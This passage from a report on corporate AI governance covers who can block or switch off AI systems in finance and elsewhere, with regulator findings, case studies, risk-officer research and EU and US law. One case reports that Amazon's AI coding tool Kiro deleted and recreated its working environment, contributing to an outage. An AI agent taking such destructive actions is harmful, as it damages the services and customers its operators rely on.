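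A firm can put someone in charge of AI without settling who can refuse a launch. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of firms said they had someone accountable for their AI framework. More than 85% of the euro area's large banks use AI. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) representative on its supervisory board, describes responsibility split between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with no clear line of accountability. Both findings can be true, because a person who answers for the framework may not answer for a particular lending model. Many banks told the ECB that they were well equipped to manage AI, but Machado said they still needed robust challenge from risk management, compliance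 and internal audit.

### Can reviewers judge the systems they see?

APRA found that many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially AI agents, automated decisions and AI-assisted code. They often checked a system only once it was in use. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these reviewers kept their formal authority but rarely knew enough to use it.

Boards, the last place a reviewer can take an objection, had a similar weakness. APRA found that many directors were still learning what they needed to know about AI to challenge management, and that they relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. If a risk officer tells the board that a claims system behaves unpredictably, a week after the vendor's polished demonstration, directors who can't judge the technical point may side with whoever sounds more confident.

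Purchased AI systems are harder to oversee. Outside companies had developed the models in 30% of the AI uses ASIC reviewed, and in all of them at four firms. One firm couldn't identify the technique behind every model it used, and told ASIC that vendors were reluctant to share more than marketing material. Another required proof that a vendor's model had been independently validated, validated it again before use, and had a process for learning about later changes. A firm can therefore get more than marketing material from its vendors, though ASIC doesn't say how large either firm was. In 2025 the FCA spoke to around 140 financial firms, and firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

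Validators often use methods that estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to a model's predictions. PRA researchers found that these methods rely on the inputs being unrelated to each other, which is rarely true of real customers. When inputs are correlated, the methods can rank unimportant ones above important ones and mislead even skilled validators. A validator might wrongly object that a model leans too heavily on postcode, or fail to notice when one does. Developers could reasonably dispute an objection based on such a ranking.

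### Who can switch a system off?

ASIC's most detailed case concerns a lender whose AI model scored applicants on how likely they were to default. The score could lead the lender to refuse someone or offer them less credit. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee said that staff had built the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it ran on. The report also said that key documentation was missing, nobody was monitoring the model properly, and the model was a "black box" whose scores nobody could explain.

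The lender kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one that its staff could explain. The criticism had an effect, but only after the model had been scoring applicants for more than a year. ASIC doesn't say who wrote the report or whether the committee had the power to suspend the model. The report proposed revising the model rather than stopping it, and noted that the model had been stable. If the lender had no other way to score applicants, the committee could not have switched the model off without slowing lending. The lender planned to use more AI because it feared falling behind competitors.

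Reviewers have more freedom to stop an AI model when a substitute is available. The PRA suggested that banks approve fallback models in advance, because an AI model can deteriorate too fast to repair, and use kill switches as a last resort. MAS found that all the banks it reviewed had contingency plans, generally for critical functions, but that possibly only a few had kill switches, for uses such as trading. APRA found that few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier.

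The PRA thought that banks checked AI models for faults too rarely, and that six months might be too long between checks for a model that keeps adjusting itself. If a lender scores 5,000 applicants a month and a fault appears at a random moment, checks every six months would find it after three months on average, by which time it would have affected about 15,000 people. Weekly checks would find it after three or four days on average, when it had affected about 600.

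ASIC found both practices. One lender noticed unexpected scores in its weekly checks, traced the cause and confirmed that no customers had been harmed. At another, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores. That lender recorded that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and did not document the effect of the change.

Waivers, which are special permissions to depart from the usual rules, might eventually show how often reviewers are overruled. Singapore's banks generally recorded them in their AI inventories. A supervisor could count them and ask how many went against a validator's advice, which would come close to an override rate. MAS published no such count. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

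### Reviewers who still cause delays

Some evidence suggests that reviewers in finance have kept more influence than these weaknesses imply. In late 2025 the Bank of England (2026) held three meetings with regulated banks and insurers on obstacles to AI. According to its summary, second-line risk functions still approach AI cautiously, which "may delay AI deployment pipelines". Participants disagreed about whether they were too cautious. They attributed the caution partly to a shortage of AI expertise and partly to a wish to show supervisors that the firm had met their expectations.

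This supports the idea that examiners strengthen the reviewers they inspect. The law can strengthen them too. Several participants said their projects had slowed because the law requires firms to assess the effect on people's data before some uses.

But a delay doesn't show that reviewers changed the result. The participants also had an interest in telling the regulator that review was slow, since the meetings were held to find out what was holding back adoption. Several said that banks couldn't keep validating generative AI and agents in the traditional way, by working out how each input affects the output, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. This may well be a better method, but it would also mean that validators could no longer refuse a model on the grounds that nobody can explain it.

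### Four companies, and the same questions for each

Supervisors usually don't name the firms they describe. Court filings, enforcement orders and press investigations do, but they focus on the harm and seldom explain how the company made its decisions. The useful questions for each case below are whether anyone was responsible for checking the system, whether they knew about the problem and objected, whether they could block the system, and which considerations prevailed.

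Zillow, a US property website, bought homes directly from owners and resold them, relying on algorithms to predict prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

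Zillow's pricing analysts checked the prices its algorithm set. Investors who sued the company allege that in 2021, under an initiative called Project Ketchup, it raised its offers to buy homes faster and stopped the analysts from changing the algorithm's prices. If so, the analysts lost the power to correct prices in general, rather than being overruled on particular homes. But they worked for the business that bought the homes, so they were closer to the first line than to an independent risk function. It isn't publicly clear what Zillow's risk and audit staff knew.

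Restricting the analysts may have looked sensible at the time, because people who adjust a good model's predictions often make them worse. Zillow had also earned more than expected on homes earlier that year, which suggested that its offers might have been too low. The push to grow took priority until the losses appeared, and then the executives themselves stopped the programme.

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had wrongly matched thousands of customers. Staff followed some of them around the store, searched them or accused them in front of others. Wrong matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

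The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it or ask either of its two vendors whether they had. After a pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the system reportedly listed media attention and customers' reaction as the only risk. The FTC described no internal reviewer who examined the danger to customers, so the case does not appear to be one in which management overruled an objection.

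Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The pilot ran for about eight years. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also requires Rite Aid to stop using any similar system later if it can't control the risks to customers, a rule the company seems not to have had before.

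In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell that it had not tested its lending models for discrimination. One of the models considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

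Earnest was a regulated lender and presumably employed compliance staff. It is unclear from the allegations whether any of them asked for the tests or had the power to insist on them. According to the attorney general, nobody carried out the relevant review, and the models kept making decisions. The settlement with the attorney general required Earnest to adopt written policies for governing its AI, test its models for unfair outcomes and set up a team to oversee them, a function it apparently lacked.

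Amazon develops AI models, so it isn't an ordinary company, but this case is about its own engineers' use of AI tools. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025 involved Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had contributed to another recent disruption, and that in both cases the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that Amazon would normally have required. Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

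Amazon attributed the December interruption to user error, saying that an engineer had broader access than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without AI. Afterwards it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of later outages, saying that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI.

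The two sides disagree more about AI's role in the December interruption than about the missing check. Both say an engineer had enough access to make a damaging change without a colleague stopping it. Nobody has shown that the usage target caused this, and engineers might have used Kiro the same way without it. Amazon added peer review afterward, which suggests it thought a second person could have helped.

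### Overruled objections are hard to find

| Case | Who could have checked it? | Did they know? | Did they object? | Could they block it? | What prevailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC's unnamed lender | A senior committee | After about ten months | An internal report criticised the model | Not stated | The model stayed for months, then the lender replaced it |
| Zillow | Pricing analysts inside the business | They saw the prices | No formal objection on record | Allegedly lost the power to change prices | Faster buying, until the losses |
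| Rite Aid | Nobody identified | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Use in hundreds of stores |
| Earnest | Nobody identified | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Models not tested for bias |
| Amazon (disputed) | A second engineer | Reportedly not asked | Had no chance to | Yes, if asked | The change went ahead |

None of the five cases clearly shows a risk function that objected and was overruled. Zillow comes closest, because the company allegedly took away its checkers' power. The Rite Aid and Earnest cases show no review of the risk that led to the harm. At Amazon an existing check reportedly didn't apply, and at the Australian lender the criticism came late. The London Whale and the Apple Card don't add a clear example either, because JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model despite their doubts and Goldman's board heard a warning along with a reassurance.

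Companies probably overrule their reviewers more often than public records show. Trend Micro's survey suggests that roughly one decision-maker in ten has seen a serious security concern about AI overridden, and many objections never leave the company. If the reviewer is a lawyer, legal privilege usually protects her advice from investigators and from people who sue. In the United States, bank examiners' findings are also generally confidential. Other objections are only spoken in a meeting, or are recorded in a risk acceptance in milder words than the reviewer used.

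Investigators may also have little need for records of internal disagreements. Proving that a company never tested a system can be enough to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and it is easier than reconstructing an argument between two managers. Still, an overruled warning would be strong evidence that the company knew about the danger, so a regulator who found one would have good reason to publish it. The absence of one from the FTC's case against Rite Aid is therefore some evidence that the FTC found none. But Rite Aid and Earnest both settled, and a company negotiating a settlement has a strong incentive to keep an embarrassing memo out of the published version.

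A few cases can't settle the matter anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers had objected and been overruled in 30% of all AI failures, and that half of those objections became public. Then 15% of failures would have a publicly known overruled objection, and four failures picked at random would include none of these about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Even if every objection became public, four failures would include none about 24% of the time.

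Public records also come from investigations that follow harm. Nobody investigates when an executive overrules a reviewer and the system works well, although this may be the most common outcome of overruling one.

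## What keeps a risk function's authority intact, and should it be able to block?

Public records of failures leave out the disasters that a strong risk function prevented. Studies that compare many companies can give better evidence, and most of them cover banks, which have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s. The results suggest that a risk officer with high standing may limit a bank's worst losses, while one appointed only to satisfy a law makes little difference. None of these studies tested the effect of a right to block launches, so the case for giving an AI governance committee a veto rests mostly on argument. That case is good for a short list of dangerous uses but weak for all other uses.

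### Do stronger risk functions change what banks do?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they recorded whether each company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether the board's risk committee had an independent director who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. They combined the six measures into an index using principal component analysis, which gives most weight to whatever the measures have in common.

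The study's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce the average fall of 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement. Companies with a stronger risk function before the financial crisis also had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits.

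A cautious bank might choose both a powerful risk officer and safe loans, in which case the officer would not be the reason the loans are safe. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed. To get closer to a cause, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' decisions should affect its losses only through its own risk function. The index was still linked to lower tail risk, although they consider the two explanations hard to separate. The result also doesn't show which features of a risk function a bank should strengthen. When they replaced the index with separate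 measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither was reliably linked to tail risk in comparisons of the same bank over time.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the University of Toronto, they examined the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer made much heavier use of the derivatives the researchers considered riskiest (credit derivatives, swaps and privately traded options), but not of futures and forwards, which are older and safer. JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The whole market for these contracts was booming, though, so this growth is weak evidence that the appointment had an effect.

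Pernell and her colleagues suggest two reasons why a risk officer might increase risk. First, risk managers had lost influence during the calm 1990s and won it back by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. By the time banks made them executives, they aimed to maximise returns relative to risk, and the new derivatives seemed to offer that. Second, managers on the trading desks may have policed their own risks less once a risk officer had that job, which Pernell and her colleagues call "organizational licensing".

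### Why the findings seem to conflict

Pernell's group asked whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how much standing the officer had. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, companies had a chief risk officer or an equivalent in about 81% of company-years, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21%. By 2008 every company in the sample had one, so having one could not explain why some did better in the crisis.

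The researchers also measured different kinds of risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a strong risk function before the crisis and the amount of derivatives trading during it. A bank can hold many derivatives and still avoid sharp one-day falls in its share price, for example if its contracts offset each other, so both findings could be true of the same bank.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies tended to have stronger risk functions if they had larger derivatives businesses or if their chief executives gained more from share price volatility. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer beforehand.

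The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk fell across the industry after the Act passed, but the law changed many other things at the same time.

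Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a chief risk officer. They could not tell from company filings whether these people reported directly to the chief executive and the board committee, as the Act required. Their result is therefore about creating the post, and it doesn't show what happens when the person in the post has authority.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. Banks that the Act forced to adopt a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to have one were less exposed to severe losses, especially if its members had more expertise in risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall. Boards that choose to have a committee probably differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the choice itself reduced their exposure.

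### What carries over to AI

An AI governance committee that a company sets up because customers or regulators expect one may resemble the committees that Dodd-Frank forced on banks. If so, having a committee, which most of the surveys of AI governance count, would be weak evidence that the company's AI systems are safer.

Licensing could also happen in product teams. One product manager whom Smith and colleagues interviewed already trusted that colleagues elsewhere had approved his product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's customer service team catches 60% of its chatbot's faults, and a new committee would independently catch half of the rest. Together they would catch 80%. If the team relaxes and catches only 30%, the two together catch 65%, barely more than the 60% the team caught alone. If the team catches less than 20%, the retailer is worse off than it was without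 a committee.

AI reviewers who tell product teams that they are there to make a better product resemble the risk managers who won back influence by promising profits. That promise got risk managers into the executive suite, but Pernell's group thinks it also changed what they wanted.

The size of the effects does not carry over to AI risk functions. A fall in the share price measures harm to shareholders, while much of the harm from AI falls on customers or job applicants and may never affect the price. A bank's risk officer sets limits on trading every day, whereas an AI governance committee mostly judges launches. Government examiners also backed the risk officers at the 72 companies in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample.

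These studies measure standing without explaining how anyone acquires it. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. It describes them building personal connections with decision makers and "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and reworking tools. An AI reviewer might do something similar by building a set of tests that product teams find useful and run without being asked. But a tool adds to reviewers' authority only if the people it restrains cannot change it on their own. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan used value at risk to limit its traders, and the traders' own office escaped the limit by rebuilding the measure. A study of two banks can't establish how often risk managers gain influence through toolmaking and personal connections, or whether their influence prevents losses.

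### Which reviewers does the law protect?

Under Dodd-Frank, a large US bank's chief risk officer must report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Federal Reserve's rules also require the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. So an executive who wants a lending model in use by June can't lawfully be the officer's only boss, and the bank should not tie the officer's bonus to the launch.

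The OCC's heightened standards, guidelines for large banks that it made formal in 2014, go further. Under them, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the head of risk, and business unit executives may not oversee risk staff. The head of lending therefore cannot fire the person a validator works for. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards*, the guidelines also cover the bank's pay and performance management and call for directors to exercise independent judgement.

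Fewer banks may soon have to meet these standards. The OCC (2025) proposed in December to raise the asset threshold for the guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, though it could still apply them to a smaller bank that it judged highly complex or unusually risky. The proposal does not appear to be final, and if it becomes final, banks could keep the same arrangements by choice. Banks that adopted them only to satisfy the OCC are the most likely to drop them, and research on Dodd-Frank suggests that these banks benefited least from them.

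Another change is already final and could matter more to a reviewer in a dispute. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted the narrower approach to supervision that they had proposed the previous October. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that examiners are to focus on material financial risks and that the new standards limit how far back they can look. The OCC's (2026) list of final rules gives 1 September as the date of the rule on unsafe or unsound practices. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers about overdraft fees, the sums may be too small to count as a material financial risk. A reviewer who objects then has less reason to expect an examiner's support, though consumer law still applies.

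Outside banking, data protection officers are unusually well protected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some companies to appoint one, including those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. Under Article 38, the company must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all personal data matters. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not have other duties that create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can exist if those duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. A company should therefore not give the job to the executive in charge of AI adoption.

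Article 38 directly addresses late consultation, and it would have helped the man who left his AI ethics job because he expected to have no protection when he exposed problems. But it covers only the data protection officer, who has a duty to inform, advise and monitor, and no right to block. It is also limited to data protection harms, and a chatbot that quotes November's prices in December breaches no data protection rule.

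Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the company has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use. Together, these rules come close to a legal duty to give someone the authority to stop a system. But the overseer monitors a system already in use and need not sit on the committee that approved it. The Act also does not classify most customer service chatbots as high-risk, so Article 26 does not cover them.

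The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The duty may therefore not yet bind a reviewer's employer, but she can still use its wording as a model for a charter.

### The case against a committee veto

A committee that meets once a month can't sensibly approve software that changes every week. A new version would wait an average of about 15 days for the next meeting, and four or five versions would be waiting by then. Some would be repairs. If the retailer's chatbot gives 20 customers a day the wrong deadline for returns, a 15-day wait for the fix means another 300 customers get a wrong answer. The committee could exempt repairs, but then somebody has to decide what counts as one. JPMorgan's investment office, for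 example, believed its new model was a repair of an old one that overstated risk.

Slow review may also push staff towards tools that nobody has reviewed, as some of BCG's interviewees feared. Suppose 100 employees want an AI writing tool. An unapproved tool has a 5% chance of leaking each user's data, and a lightly reviewed one has a 1% chance. If ten employees go around the light review, the company should expect 1.4 leaks. A heavier review cuts the approved tool's chance to 0.5%, but it takes three months and 40 employees go around it, so the expected number of leaks rises to 2.3. With these numbers, the heavier review leads to more leaks than the light one if more than 20 employees avoid it. Nobody has measured the real rates. IBM's figures show a sharp rise in incidents involving shadow AI at breached companies, but they don't show that strict review caused it.

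The OneTrust and Grant Thornton surveys seem to support the complaint that review holds projects back, but neither shows whether the delayed projects were any good, and a committee that stopped only harmful systems would draw the same complaints.

A better objection is that a veto also enforces reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are harmful. Reviewers object to eight of those and, wrongly, to 18 of the 90 sound ones. If reviewers can only advise, sponsors accept some of the 26 objections and launch the other systems anyway. A veto would stop those launches too, of harmful and sound systems alike. The right to block is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits the company gives up.

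| Situation (per 100 proposals) | Extra harmful systems a veto stops | Extra sound systems a veto stops | A veto pays if one harmful launch costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors override half of all objections | 4 | 9 | 2.25 times the value of a sound system |
| Sponsors judge well, and override 2 correct objections and 12 mistaken ones | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Sponsors judge badly, and override 6 correct objections and 12 mistaken ones | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
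| Low-risk tools, 1 in 100 harmful, half of objections overridden | 0.4 | 9.9 | About 25 times |

The bottom row illustrates the argument against giving a committee a veto over low-risk tools. When almost every proposal is sound, nearly everything a veto stops is sound too, so the veto is worthwhile only if the rare harmful proposal would cause a very large loss. For more dangerous uses, whether a veto is worthwhile depends heavily on how well sponsors judge objections. An executive who bears a tenth of the loss from a failed launch, like the head of customer service in the earlier example, has a reason to override correct objections as well as mistaken ones.

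A veto has another drawback that the table doesn't include. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that product managers may hide problems from reviewers who can block a launch. If they do, reviewers will catch fewer than eight of the ten harmful systems.

### The case for one

People who do this work have asked for a veto. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry, then presented early findings at a workshop during a large machine learning conference, where participants worked in groups on a scenario about a company that makes AI products. Several groups argued that a company should ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all before asking how to make it fair. If the answer is no, the work has to stop, and an adviser whose job is to improve the product can't stop it.

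These groups recommended giving the power to people at many levels, including individual employees protected as whistleblowers, oversight committees, board members and outside investors. They thought it most important that a decision to stop "cannot be overruled by other considerations". In the interviews, several practitioners said that colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior, and a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said, "More senior people are making the decisions." A veto would therefore give junior reviewers some of the influence that otherwise comes with seniority.

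The workshop's proposal goes too far for an ordinary company, because mistaken vetoes add up when many people can each block a system. If ten people each independently object to 3% of sound systems, about 26% of sound systems would meet an objection that nobody could overrule (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The participants were also attending a conference session on responsible AI, so they probably don't represent the executives who would have to accept the veto.

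Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a narrower design. They are concerned with military uses of AI research, but ordinary companies could copy it. Conditions written in advance would trigger the veto, a group would decide instead of one person, the other side could appeal, and nobody could punish the people who used it. Their precedents include research ethics boards and companies' own compliance with export controls. Ordinary companies already accept that a sales director can't ship goods against an export ban. But the law backs refusals in those fields, while an AI governance committee usually has only its charter.

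Sahoo and colleagues' mathematical argument adds less. They model a chain of n people who share responsibility, each with probability α of coordinating with the others, and calculate the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce as αⁿ⁻¹/n. With their default values of six people and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. They set it at 100% when there is a veto, so the calculation assumes that a veto works. The JPMorgan case gives reason to doubt this, because its reviewers had the right to refuse a model and approved it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the risk that others could capture a veto, and they call for studies of real veto decisions.

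The complaint about monthly meetings applies to approving every release, but a veto doesn't have to cover every release. The retailer's committee could hold a veto over the first launch of a hiring tool, or over letting the chatbot issue refunds on its own, and leave weekly updates to other controls. It would then have a handful of decisions a year and could meet for each one.

A veto may also matter even if the committee never records a refusal. The head of customer service can ignore an advisory committee's request to pass refunds to a human, but she has a reason to agree if the committee can withhold approval. The banks in Singapore's review used a version of this, since validators had to agree to the developers' fixes before launch.

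EY reports that nearly all organisations using formal assurance reviews found problems, which suggests that some faulty systems would go live without review. The finding doesn't show that reviewers need the power to block a launch, because many teams will fix a problem once they know about it.

A veto is best suited to AI uses in which a mistake does serious harm that nobody can undo, because switching the system off afterwards would be too late. A company can correct a wrong price and refund the customer, but it can't easily find and compensate applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejected two years ago, or take back medical records that an AI agent sent to the wrong firm.

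### What could replace committee approval?

For most other uses, a company can choose among controls that don't require a committee to approve each launch. Each addresses a different weakness, and no researcher seems to have compared them with committee approval.

| Control | Which step of erosion it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop live systems | Pilots that become permanent, and conditions that lapse | Nothing can take the system's place |
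| Risk tiers with deadlines for reviewers | More proposals than reviewers can examine | Teams understate the risk |
| Release checks built into software | Late consultation, and updates that change an approved system | Tests miss rare or unfamiliar harms |
| A named owner for each accepted risk | Sponsors who sign for their own risks, and risks that people forget | The owner bears little of the loss |
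| Reports of overrides to the board | Overruled objections that nobody else sees | Directors lack time or expertise |

Authority to stop a live system works only if someone notices the fault and the company can manage without the system. The evidence comes from a few cases, such as the Australian lender whose weekly checks caught unexpected scores and the one that kept its "black box" model for months, possibly because it had no substitute. A company could require each sponsor to name a fallback before launch and switch to it once as a drill. The drill would also show reviewers how long a shutdown takes, which most people in ISACA's poll did not know. One of Rakova's interviewees suggested a dedicated role for checking systems after deployment, and the person in that role would be a natural choice to hold the authority to stop them.

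Risk tiers need a rule for what happens when reviewers miss their deadline. Automatic approval would reward sponsors for submitting complicated proposals in busy months, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed committee block projects it has never read. A better rule would send the proposal to an executive outside the sponsor's unit, who must either sign for the unreviewed risk or find more reviewers. That makes the shortage visible to somebody who can fix it. The New South Wales questionnaire shows that sorting can be fast, though BCG doesn't report how many systems it sorted correctly.

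British supervisors found inventories that did not match the banks' own tiering policies, so somebody also has to check the lower tiers. In the earlier illustration, triage left two harmful proposals a month unreviewed. If reviewers examined a random 10% of the unreviewed systems, and recognised a harmful one when they saw it, they would have a 47% chance of finding at least one within three months and a 92% chance within a year. They would catch only about one in ten of those harmful systems, but teams would know that reviewers might discover an understated risk.

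Release checks build the reviewers' judgement into the software that puts a new version live. The retailer's lawyers could write 500 questions about returns, prices and refunds, and the software would block any version that answered one of them wrongly. The test has a 99% chance of catching a version that gets 1% of such questions wrong at random (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The chance falls to 39% if the version gets one in 1,000 wrong, and to about 5% if it gets one in 10,000 wrong. The check would run every week without a meeting, and would also apply when the vendor replaces the underlying model, provided the vendor lets the retailer test first.

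JPMorgan's spreadsheets are a good argument for such checks. Software that refused to run an unautomated model after a set date would have enforced the condition that the bank's reviewers never followed up. The peer review that Amazon added after its December 2025 interruption is a simpler check. These cases suggest that companies find the checks useful, but they don't show how many failures the checks prevent. Reviewers have to control the questions and the pass mark, or a team in a hurry will lower it.

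Naming an owner for each accepted risk addresses the confusion that Ahlawat and colleagues described, in which ethics staff could not tell whether a team had accepted a risk or forgotten it. Rakova's interviewees also said it helps to have processes that hold teams to their commitments, though these were not yet widespread. A name alone is a weak control, since most British financial firms have someone accountable for their AI framework and supervisors in several countries still find gaps. Ownership is a stronger control if the owner's budget pays for a failure, and if the acceptance expires after, say, six months, so that someone has to review the risk before renewing it. When the owner leaves the company, the risk should pass to a named successor.

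Reporting overrides to the board has the best research behind it, though that research is indirect. Ellul and Yerramilli found that some companies had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during the crisis, and that this seemed to come mainly from better board oversight, more than from the risk officer's relative pay. Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees, who described active monitoring and stressed direct access to senior risk staff. The chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time, so a long list of AI overrides might get little attention. Australian supervisors found that many directors still lacked the knowledge to challenge management on AI.

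A report to the board on overridden objections should be short and include how each system turned out. If executives overrode ten objections in a year and nine of those systems worked well, the directors might conclude that the reviewers object too often. If the tenth cost more than the other nine earned, they might conclude that executives take too much risk. Executives may also respond by discouraging written objections, which would lower the override rate. A board can guard against this by asking the head of risk, without other executives present, which objections never reached the report.
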